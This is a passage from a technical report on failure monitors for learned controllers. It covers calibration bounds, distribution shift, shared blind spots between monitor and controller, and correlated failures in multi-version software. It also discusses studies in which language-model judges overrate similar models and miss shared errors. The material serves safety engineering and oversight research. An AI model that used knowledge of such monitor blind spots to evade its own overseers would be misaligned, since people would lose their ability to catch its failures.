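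The same calibration target also led to very different false-alarm rates. If each of ReAP's two scores has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the combined rate can be as high as $2\alpha$. In one evaluation with a 15% target for each score, the monitor raised a false alarm on 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs (28%) but on only 3 of 90 successful $\pi_0$ runs (3%). The calibration did not limit missed failures, and the monitor missed 13 of 75 with OpenVLA (17%) and 9 of 60 with $\pi_0$ (15%).

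In a further test, the researchers trained each monitor on seven of the ten household tasks, then calibrated and tested it on the other three. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.770 when training covered all ten tasks, and five other methods scored between 0.592 and 0.661. Since the thresholds were calibrated on the new tasks, outdated calibration can't explain the weak results. The monitors' scores separated failures from successes less well on tasks that weren't in their training data.

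### Clutter, new lighting and reworded instructions

Engineers often have no calibration runs from the new conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) tested SAFE in this situation on a physical robot arm. The researchers trained and calibrated SAFE on a fixed set of pick-and-place tasks, then evaluated it on runs with clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects, new starting positions and reworded instructions.

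Their own method, SAFECAST, adds perturbed runs to the probe's training data, the calibration data or both. To make these runs, the researchers put extra objects on the table or rephrase the instruction, let the robot attempt the task again, and label the run by its outcome. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over nine settings of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

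| Method | $\pi_0$, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | $\pi_0$, real robot | $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Perturbed training data only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Perturbed calibration data only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real robot with $\pi_0$, a monitor that always predicts failure had an F1 score of 0.73, higher than SAFE and every version of SAFECAST. This is partly a weakness of the F1 score. The monitor catches every failure, and its score implies that about 58% of the test runs failed, so most of its alarms were correct. But it would also stop every successful run, which makes it unusable.

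But SAFE's low score also reflects a real problem. At the 10% setting, its F1 score with $\pi_0$ was 0.17. Given the share of runs that failed, SAFE must have caught less than a quarter of the failures to score this low. A threshold chosen to limit false alarms under the original conditions therefore missed most failures under the new ones. The F1 score at this setting rose to 0.30 when both the training and calibration data included perturbed data, and to 0.45 when only the training data did.

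On the real robot, perturbed training data helped more than perturbed calibration data, with F1 scores of 0.81 for training alone and 0.75 for calibration alone. These scores don't support the researchers' suggestion that calibration was the larger problem for $\pi_0$-FAST. The greater benefit from training data is consistent with ReAP's results on new tasks, where a new threshold didn't make up for the monitor's weak score. Adding more kinds of perturbation didn't always help. In simulation, training and calibrating on many changes of lighting, table texture and sentence structure generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and simple paraphrases.

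The paper also reports areas under the ROC curve, including 0.26 for SAFE on the real robot with $\pi_0$. These areas seem to be calculated differently from usual, so 0.26 doesn't necessarily mean that SAFE did far worse than guessing. The researchers compute the catch rate and false-alarm rate at each setting of $\alpha$ and take the area under the resulting points, apparently without extending the curve to its two ends. If a monitor's false-alarm rate never rises above 40%, its area can't exceed 0.4, even if it catches every failure. Always predicting failure gets an area of 0 in the paper, although the usual calculation would give 0.5. A higher area may therefore mean that the monitor separates failures from successes better, or just that its false-alarm rates cover a wider range.

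All these figures compare monitors under changed conditions, so they measure how much the perturbed data helped, not how far SAFE's performance fell from its level under the original conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability. The monitor may still get worse if the robot meets a kind of change missing from the perturbed runs, and no bound limits how much worse.

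### A bound on misses for the taxiing aircraft

A bound on missed failures can explicitly include the effect of changed conditions. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) derived such a bound in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* and tested it on a simulated taxiing aircraft. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. In their version, the computer accepts a steering command only if the aircraft could still brake to a stop without leaving the runway.

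This plan allows for errors in the network's estimates of up to 1.3 metres sideways and 7 degrees in heading. The researchers call any larger error a fault. If the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first fault, the aircraft can follow its last braking plan and stay on the runway. So the system's safety depends on how often the monitor misses that first fault.

To calibrate the monitor, engineers run the system with a supervisor that has access to the aircraft's true position and brakes at the first fault. They record the anomaly score at that moment. Each run supplies at most one score, which avoids the problem that successive images aren't exchangeable. In operation, the monitor compares the current score with the recorded ones and raises an alarm unless nearly all of the recorded faults scored higher. The chance that it misses a fault then satisfies

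$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P')$$

The first term, $\delta$, is the risk that engineers choose to accept. A smaller $\delta$ lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

The second term, the same $1/(m+1)$ as before, accounts for the limited number of recorded faults, $|\mathcal{A}|$. Only runs with a fault add to $|\mathcal{A}|$, so 1,000 flawless calibration runs would contribute nothing. Engineers need more than 19 recorded faults to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% under unchanged conditions without constant alarms.

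The last term measures how much faults in operation differ from faults in calibration. $P$ is the distribution of the true state, the network's estimate and the anomaly score at the first fault of a calibration run, and $P'$ is the corresponding distribution in operation. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

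Suppose, for illustration, that engineers choose $\delta = 0.03$ and have 49 recorded faults. Under unchanged conditions, the bound is 0.03 + 0.02 = 5%. If 30% of faults in operation come from blowing snow and resemble nothing in the calibration runs, the distance is 0.3 and the bound rises to 35%. The monitor might still catch every snow fault, but the bound must include the case where it misses them all.

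In the experiment, the network learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the aircraft taxied in weather that could turn to rain or snow during the run. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. Its miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting, and it raised almost no false alarms even with a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the test runs in which the monitor triggered braking would otherwise have ended in failure.

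These are good results, but the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather and used the same control method. Although the network had not been trained on rain, the calibration runs included it. The control method matters because the controller influences where the aircraft is when a fault occurs. The last term was therefore zero by design, and the experiment confirms only the other two.

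Engineers can reduce those two terms by accepting more false alarms and recording more faults, but Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can bound the last term tightly without further assumptions. To estimate it, engineers would need recordings of faults under the new conditions, and with enough of those they could recalibrate the monitor. Without such recordings, they don't know how good the guarantee is.

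Engineers add a monitor largely because the network may fail when conditions change, but a change in conditions also invalidates the calibration. For this purpose the guarantee is circular, because it assumes that conditions have not changed. It is strongest for ordinary mistakes in familiar conditions and for kinds of weather that engineers expected and recorded, and weakest in conditions they did not plan for, such as an unexpected first snowfall.

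Engineers can detect some changes in conditions by checking the monitor's alarms. If it stops 20% of aircraft instead of the expected 5%, and inspections show that most of them were on course, engineers know that the calibration is out of date. But if the new conditions produce failures with ordinary scores, the alarm rate can stay at 5% while the miss rate rises, and engineers may not find out until there is an accident.

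## What happens when the monitor has the same blind spots as the controller?

A monitor is most likely to score a failure as normal when it depends on the same information as the controller. A shared blind spot is a set of inputs on which the controller is wrong and the monitor is likely to miss the failure. An average catch rate can hide such a blind spot. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a taxiing aircraft's failures. It might miss a tenth of every kind of failure, or it might miss only those in which the aircraft follows painted side strips, if these make up a tenth of the total. At an airport with many side strips, a monitor with that blind spot would miss most failures.

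### How a monitor inherits the controller's errors

A learned monitor can inherit errors through its training data, the network's internal features, the sensor, or the labels and written requirements.

Engineers usually train the monitor on the same images as the controller, so the same cases are missing from both networks' training. Suppose the centreline was the brightest line on the pavement in every training image. The taxiing network could learn to follow the brightest line, because that shortcut works on every image, and so could four more copies trained on the same images. If they did, all five would steer by the edge line on a taxiway with a worn centreline and a freshly painted edge line. Their answers would agree, so an ensemble monitor would raise no alarm. Gupta and colleagues observed something similar when the five networks in their ensemble gave similar wrong estimates in one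 region of states.

The monitor no longer shares the controller's blind spots if it learns from images that the controller never had, such as pictures of worn markings or recordings of failures. But those images would improve the controller too, and once engineers add them to its training set, both components have the same blind spots again. Reserving some images for the monitor would probably make the controller slightly worse.

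A monitor that shares a sensor with the controller is exposed to the same sensor errors, even if the two have nothing else in common. Suppose a hard landing turns the camera mount by three degrees. The images are still sharp and show ordinary pavement, but the network processes them as if the camera pointed straight ahead. Any monitor that uses only this camera receives the same ordinary images. A GPS receiver or an inertial sensor would avoid this problem if the monitor used it to check the network's estimates. In the runway experiment described below, one monitor had the aircraft's true position but only checked whether the aircraft was on a permitted approach path. Blurring the camera images didn't change the position data, so this monitor couldn't react.

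Wrong labels are harder to notice because the test uses them too. The taxiing aircraft's camera is on its right wing, say three metres from the fuselage. Suppose the labelling software records the camera's distance from the centreline instead of the fuselage's. The network learns these labels well and keeps the camera above the centreline, which puts the fuselage three metres to the left. A monitor trained on the same labels to predict the network's errors learns to predict none, and it appears correct when tested against those labels. Measuring the aircraft's position on the pavement independently, even with a tape measure, would reveal the mistake.

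*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found errors of this kind in language models that answered science questions. Four models gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions, and the paper counts four of these cases as genuine shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key expressed the energy per gram. The models had followed the same unit convention, so comparing their answers could not reveal the problem.

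Written requirements can also have gaps. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that checks the output of a car's perception network against rules, for example that a nearby pedestrian must not vanish from one moment to the next. In 100 difficult simulated scenarios, the network failed silently 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of them. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With only 31 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The paper attributes the misses to "a specification gap, not a monitor failure", but an undetected failure can endanger a pedestrian whatever its cause. If the engineers who wrote the controller's requirements also write the monitor's rules, they may overlook the same situation in both. A separate team that starts from the possible accidents is more likely to find it.

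### Why shared features lose information for good

For internal features, the problem follows from a short proof. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations that image $x$ produces at the layer the monitor reads. The rest of the network, $g$, turns them into a position estimate $f(x)$, and the monitor, $h$, turns them into an anomaly score $s(x)$:

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)), \qquad s(x) = h(\phi(x))$$

Now take two images with the same activations, $\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2)$. It follows at once that

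$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s(x_1) = s(x_2)$$

Suppose $x_1$ shows the aircraft on the centreline and $x_2$ shows it on a painted side strip eight metres away. If the network has discarded whatever distinguishes the strip from the centreline, it estimates an error of zero metres in both cases. The monitor gives both images the same score, so it either stops the aircraft on the centreline or lets it follow the strip. Training the monitor for longer, or on recorded failures, can't help, because its input is the same for both images.

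Two real images rarely produce exactly the same activations, but the argument extends to activations that merely overlap. Let $P_{\text{wrong}}$ and $P_{\text{right}}$ be the distributions of the activations when the network is wrong and when it is right, and let $A$ be the set of activations on which the monitor raises an alarm. The catch rate is then $r = P_{\text{wrong}}(A)$ and the false-alarm rate is $P_{\text{right}}(A)$, written $a$ here. The catch rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions:

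$$r \le a + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{wrong}}, P_{\text{right}})$$

If the distance is 0.3 and a monitor is allowed false alarms on 1% of correct outputs, it can catch at most 31% of failures, however engineers design it. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the distance for a real taxiing network.

The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, described earlier, comes close to this situation, since it gave dogs almost the same activations as cats. Li and colleagues add that scores based on the network's output have the same weakness. The network computes its output from those activations, so a score such as softmax confidence can't restore a distinction that an earlier layer has lost.

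The monitor can avoid this limit by also reading the image itself, an earlier layer, or the features of a separately trained network. An earlier layer retains more of the image, including harmless changes in light and texture that may cause false alarms.

### What internal features can reveal

A monitor that reads only the image has the opposite limitation, because it gives an image the same score whichever network is steering. This probably explains why the autoencoder did so much worse than the attention maps on the deliberately faulty networks in the driving experiment by Grewal and colleagues. Three seconds before the car left the track, the autoencoder caught 41% of these failures and the attention maps caught 91%. Only 43% of the attention maps' alarms in this part of the test were correct, but the internal signals still contained warnings that the sunny images did not. Reading both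 the image and the activations avoids each limitation, but it produces more false alarms if either signal can trigger one.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared a monitor that uses a neural network's activations with two that don't. The network, a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector, draws a box around the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They started with 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio and removed the 36% that showed the runway from outside the permitted approach path. They trained the network on 6,410 of the remaining images, from 22 runways, and used the other 1,458 for validation.

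Each of the 2,212 test images showed exactly one of 79 other runways. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a wrong box.

The three monitors are the ones compared above. The ODD monitor checks the approach path, the OOD monitor checks four image statistics, and the OMS monitor checks the activations behind each detected runway. The shares below come from the published results.

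| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% |
| Path and statistics | 37% | 34% |
| Path and activations | 37% | 25% |
| Statistics and activations | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains from the separate monitors as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but gains from random alarms would add up in much the same way. The path monitor and the image statistics did little better than chance, each rejecting almost as large a share of the correctly handled images as of the mishandled ones. Only the activation monitor clearly separated the two groups, which fits the advantage of internal features on ordinary images.

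The researchers then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, which gave 15 versions of the test set. The table shows the strongest version of each corruption.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Statistics: errors caught | Statistics: correct rejected | Activations: errors caught | Activations: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
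| Out-of-focus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Random noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The activation monitor caught errors on 4.7% of all images and missed them on 76.9%. The four simple image statistics caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the network had got right. They correctly detected that something was wrong with the images, but couldn't identify which ones the network could still use. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. That seems reasonable for an aircraft that can brake to a stop, but less so for one about to land, which has fewer options.

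The activation monitor did worse than chance here, rejecting 46% of the correct images and only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it checks only the activations behind boxes the network has drawn. If the network finds no runway, the monitor has nothing to check and the image passes. When the network finds the runway through heavy noise, the activations look unusual and trigger an alarm.

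The results on the uncorrupted images support this explanation. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct, which implies that it drew no box on about 10% of the images. Every test image contained a runway, so all of those were errors. The activation monitor caught errors on only 4% of the images, so it must have missed most of them. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the network draws no box would have caught them all with no false alarms. By this estimate, that rule alone would have caught about as many errors as the three monitors together.

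The 4.7% figure is therefore weaker evidence for a shared blind spot than it appears. The network's failures did cause the monitor to fail, but other software can easily notice an empty result, so these failures were hardly silent. The experiment also changes the signal and the way the monitor scores it at the same time. A cleaner test would apply the same kind of score to the image and to several layers of the network, and count only images on which the network drew a wrong box.

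### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

If sharing features is a problem, engineers could train the monitor as a separate network, but this helps only if that network makes different mistakes from the controller. The largest studies of whether separate networks make different mistakes concern language models. These are relevant to monitoring because engineers already use them to judge other models and, in Sentinel, robots.

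Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models, tested on questions with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed 99.9% of the time.

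Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the collection of 71, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. Part of the link with accuracy may come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked as making the same mistake.

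Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. In this report's terms, each of those acceptances is a miss caused by an error that the grader shared with the model it was checking.

A similar bias appears when the judge reads free-text answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they agree than two independent models of the same accuracy would:

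$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities the models give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both choose the correct answer on 64% of questions and the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.75, the similarity is 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

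All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more accurate, even when the models came from different developers. Their preliminary analysis suggests that using a different network architecture may not be enough to prevent this. They acknowledge that these results are correlations, and to establish the cause they would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

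In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how a model adopts answers from an outside source. Among sources with the same error rate, the most harmful is the one whose errors match the mistake the model was already inclined to make. A monitor that receives the controller's answer along with the image may likewise be misled most by errors it was already inclined to make.

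Multiple-choice questions are very different from camera images, and the figures don't transfer to a taxiing aircraft, but there is some evidence from vision too. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on following a path through a picture and reporting a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Thousands of wrong sequences were possible, so chance can't explain the agreement. Asking the same model twice is therefore a weak check on whether an aircraft is following the right line.

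Shared mistakes may also be harder to expose by altering the image. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) altered images that a model had misclassified. The model kept its wrong answer in 61% of cases when at least three quarters of the models from other families had made the same mistake on the original image, and in 27% when at most a quarter had. In a second, more varied set of tests, the figures were 19% and 6%. The paper doesn't control for the model's confidence, so shared errors may persist only because models are more confident in them. Either way, a monitor that alters the image slightly and checks whether the estimate changes would miss shared errors more often than other errors.

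Combining several detectors can't repair an error they all make. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give the example of two detectors applied to a scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The combined system gets at most two of the three objects right under any voting rule. Nagao and Machida therefore recommend measuring which errors the detectors share before choosing a voting rule.

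A human observer may help more than another network. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people's and models' mistakes on distorted pictures and found that people's mistakes were more like other people's than like those of almost any model. A person watching the taxiway camera would probably miss different things than the network would, although a shifted camera mount could mislead both.

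### Measuring the monitor on the controller's hardest cases

Agreement between models is only indirect evidence. A direct test runs the monitor on the controller's own failures and checks whether it catches a smaller share as the remaining failures get harder. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli ran this test with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved the driving network at five stages of training and ran each version on 2,400 trips with varying traffic. They then replayed each crash with a monitor that could brake in the last two seconds. The monitor was ordinary software that measured obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner that the driving network didn't use.

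Without the monitor, the first version of the network crashed 0.95 times per kilometre in normal traffic, and the last version crashed 0.29 times. Between those versions, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. Some of the crashes it didn't prevent may have followed a late alarm rather than no alarm. Still, the monitor itself hadn't changed, and it shared neither training data nor a sensor with the network. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations in which the monitor was useful.

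Suppose the taxiing aircraft's controller fails 80 times in snow, where the monitor catches 90% of failures, and 20 times on side strips, where it catches 20%. The monitor catches 76 of the 100 failures. Retraining the controller then removes 70 of the snow failures. The monitor now catches 9 of the 10 that remain in snow and 4 of the 20 on side strips, so its catch rate drops from 76% to 43%. The aircraft is still safer, because missed failures have fallen from 24 to 17.

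In one comparison by Terrosi and colleagues, however, the car became less safe. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, a later version of the network crashed 26% less often than an earlier one when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it. Removing old failures alone can't produce that result, so further training must have added failures that the monitor couldn't prevent. The networks were immature and crashed far more than any real car, and the researchers present the result only as proof that the effect can occur. They conclude that engineers need to test the controller and monitor together after every retraining.

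The 2026 runway results allow a similar check on a learned monitor, but they vary the severity of the image corruption instead of the amount of training. As noise raised the network's error rate from 32% to 60% and then 82%, the share of errors that the activation monitor caught fell from 12% to 6% and stayed there. As brightness raised the error rate from 28% to 45% and then 61%, the share caught rose from 23% to 28% and then 34%. A catch rate measured under mild corruption can therefore be too high or too low for severe corruption, depending on the type.

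## How much does a second, different monitor add?

If one monitor misses too many failures, engineers can add another that works differently, but the gain may be smaller than it would be if the two monitors' misses were independent. With independent misses, two monitors that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1%. Software engineers made a similar assumption of independence from the late 1970s, when they began to run several separately written programs side by side. Experiments then showed that the programs failed together far more often than independence predicted, and the mathematics that explains this applies to monitors too.

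### The rule for undetected failures

For one controller and one monitor, the rule is

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{controller wrong}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{controller wrong})$$

This always holds, but the last factor is the miss rate on the failures this controller has in operation. Engineers often know only an average miss rate on other failures, such as those they caused by covering the centreline with dirt. Suppose, for illustration, that the taxiing controller fails once in 1,000 runs and the monitor missed 1% of the test failures. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in 100,000 runs. If half of the controller's failures in operation involve painted side strips, and the monitor misses all of those, the true rate is about one in 2,000.

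A monitor can also be a second version of the controller. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes one on the Airbus A310, where two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and backup procedures took over. A taxiing aircraft could compare the position estimates of two networks in the same way. The comparison can miss a serious error only if both estimates are wrong, so the rate of undetected failures is at most the chance that both are wrong.

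Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the exact chance for two known components A and B:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P_A P_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\Omega_A, \Omega_B)$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two failure rates, and $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ equal 1 on inputs where the corresponding component is wrong and 0 elsewhere. The covariance is positive if the two components tend to be wrong on the same inputs. Multiplying the failure rates assumes the covariance is zero.

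### Why separate development doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the covariance is usually positive on average, even if the teams that build the components never communicate. They imagine the population of all programs that teams might write for a task. The difficulty of an input, $\theta(x)$, is the share of those programs that fail on it. A program picked at random then fails on a random input with probability

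$$p = E[\theta(X)]$$

Now pick two programs independently. On one particular input $x$, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

because the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The first term is the independent estimate. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

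Suppose that 2% of camera images are hard, and that each network is wrong on half of those and none of the rest. Each network is then wrong on 1% of all images, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of images. But both are wrong on a quarter of the hard images, which is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% of all images, or fifty times as many. The difference, 0.49%, is the variance of the error probability across images.

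The two networks don't influence each other in this example. When the first one is wrong, the image must be a hard one, so the chance that the second is also wrong rises from 1% to 50%. In general, dividing the joint probability by $p$ gives

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))}{p}$$

A low failure rate therefore doesn't imply independence. Rare failures that all come from the same few inputs are strongly dependent.

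Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how variation in difficulty across inputs affects a system that takes a majority vote. In one example, a single program fails with probability 0.0002, and all programs are correct on about 99% of inputs. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the assumed variation in difficulty, it takes seventeen. They chose the variation for illustration because nobody had measured it.

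Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring difficulty would take many independently written programs. This is less of an obstacle with neural networks, because engineers can train fifty copies and count how many get each labelled test image wrong. But the count covers only the variation between training runs and the kinds of image in the test set.

### Choosing components with different weaknesses

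Engineers can do better by making the second component deliberately different. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If methods A and B have different difficulty functions, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

The covariance can now be negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. A and B then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

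In the example above, suppose that B is also wrong on half of its hard images, which make up 2% of all images, but that none of them are hard for A. The two are never wrong together. If a quarter of A's hard images are also hard for B, both are wrong on 0.125% of images. This is a quarter of the rate for two components of the same kind, but still 12.5 times the rate if their errors were independent. To match the independent rate, A and B could share no more than 2% of their hard images.

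A mixed pair is at least never worse than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. The reason is that $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ can't be negative, so

$$\theta_A\theta_B \le \frac{\theta_A^2 + \theta_B^2}{2}$$

for every input. But difference alone isn't enough, as Littlewood and colleagues note, because a very different component may also be a much weaker one. If B were wrong on 60% of all images regardless of difficulty, its errors would be independent of A's, and the pair would be wrong together on 0.6% of images. Two components of type A manage 0.5%.

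Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. One experiment did find negative covariance, but the setting was contrived, and the estimate required 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other.

Different sensors don't guarantee independence either. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same argument to hardware: if the failure probability of components varies with their environment, redundant components fail together more often than independent ones would. A monitor based on GPS avoids the camera's errors, but it needs a map to calculate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. If the airport has repainted the centreline in a different place, and both the monitor's map and the controller's training labels use the old one, the monitor and controller will agree on the wrong position.

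Keeping components different also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used different software versions in the A320, A330 and A340, although certification didn't depend on them. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements, and separate versions would share those mistakes.

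### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested independence directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to determine whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

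The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the 241 results it produced for each case with those of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

At least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The failure rates in the paper imply that independent programs would have failed together in about 126, so shared failures were about ten times as common as expected. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

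The results for particular pairs vary far more than the average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. Only 0.3 shared failures would be expected if the two programs failed independently. With the Irvine program as the controller and the Virginia program as its monitor, the monitor would have had an average failure rate of 0.03%, but it would have been wrong on 35% of the controller's failures. Another pair failed together 15 times, where 11 would be expected under independence. Some pairs of programs from the two universities thus failed almost independently and others far from independently, and nobody could have told which from the way the students worked.

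Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. In one pair of programs, this second fault caused 231 failures in the first program and 37 in the second, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", as the difficulty model would suggest.

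Redundancy still helped a great deal. Single programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on about 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on roughly 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

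Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop multi-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment was a small class project with a casual development process and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six flight-control programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

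Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns failures on the same input. Different faults can cause programs to fail together, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson explain in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. They also note that the study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ than the specification in their own experiment did.

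They cite a comparison of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes that many programmers make. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics and used a development method close to UCLA's, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

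Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, partly because they concluded only that failures were not independent for this particular task. Their critics had no measurements to support the claim that better development reduces shared failures, though they may be right.

The critics' objection to counting all joint failures has more force for monitors than it had in the original dispute. They argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, since different wrong answers reveal a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed, which is true of a program that must keep an aircraft in the air. But an aircraft on a taxiway can brake when two estimates disagree, even if both are wrong, so counting all joint failures overstates the danger there.

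The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again producing many versions of the same program, because language models have made them easy to write.

### Stacking monitors

The same formulas apply to two monitors watching one controller if we count only the cases in which the controller is wrong and treat a miss as a monitor's failure. The controller's error goes undetected only if both monitors miss it. Suppose 20% of the controller's failures are hard to detect, and each monitor misses half of those and catches all the rest. Each monitor also raises a false alarm on 5% of good runs, independently of the others, and any alarm stops the aircraft. All figures in the table are illustrative.

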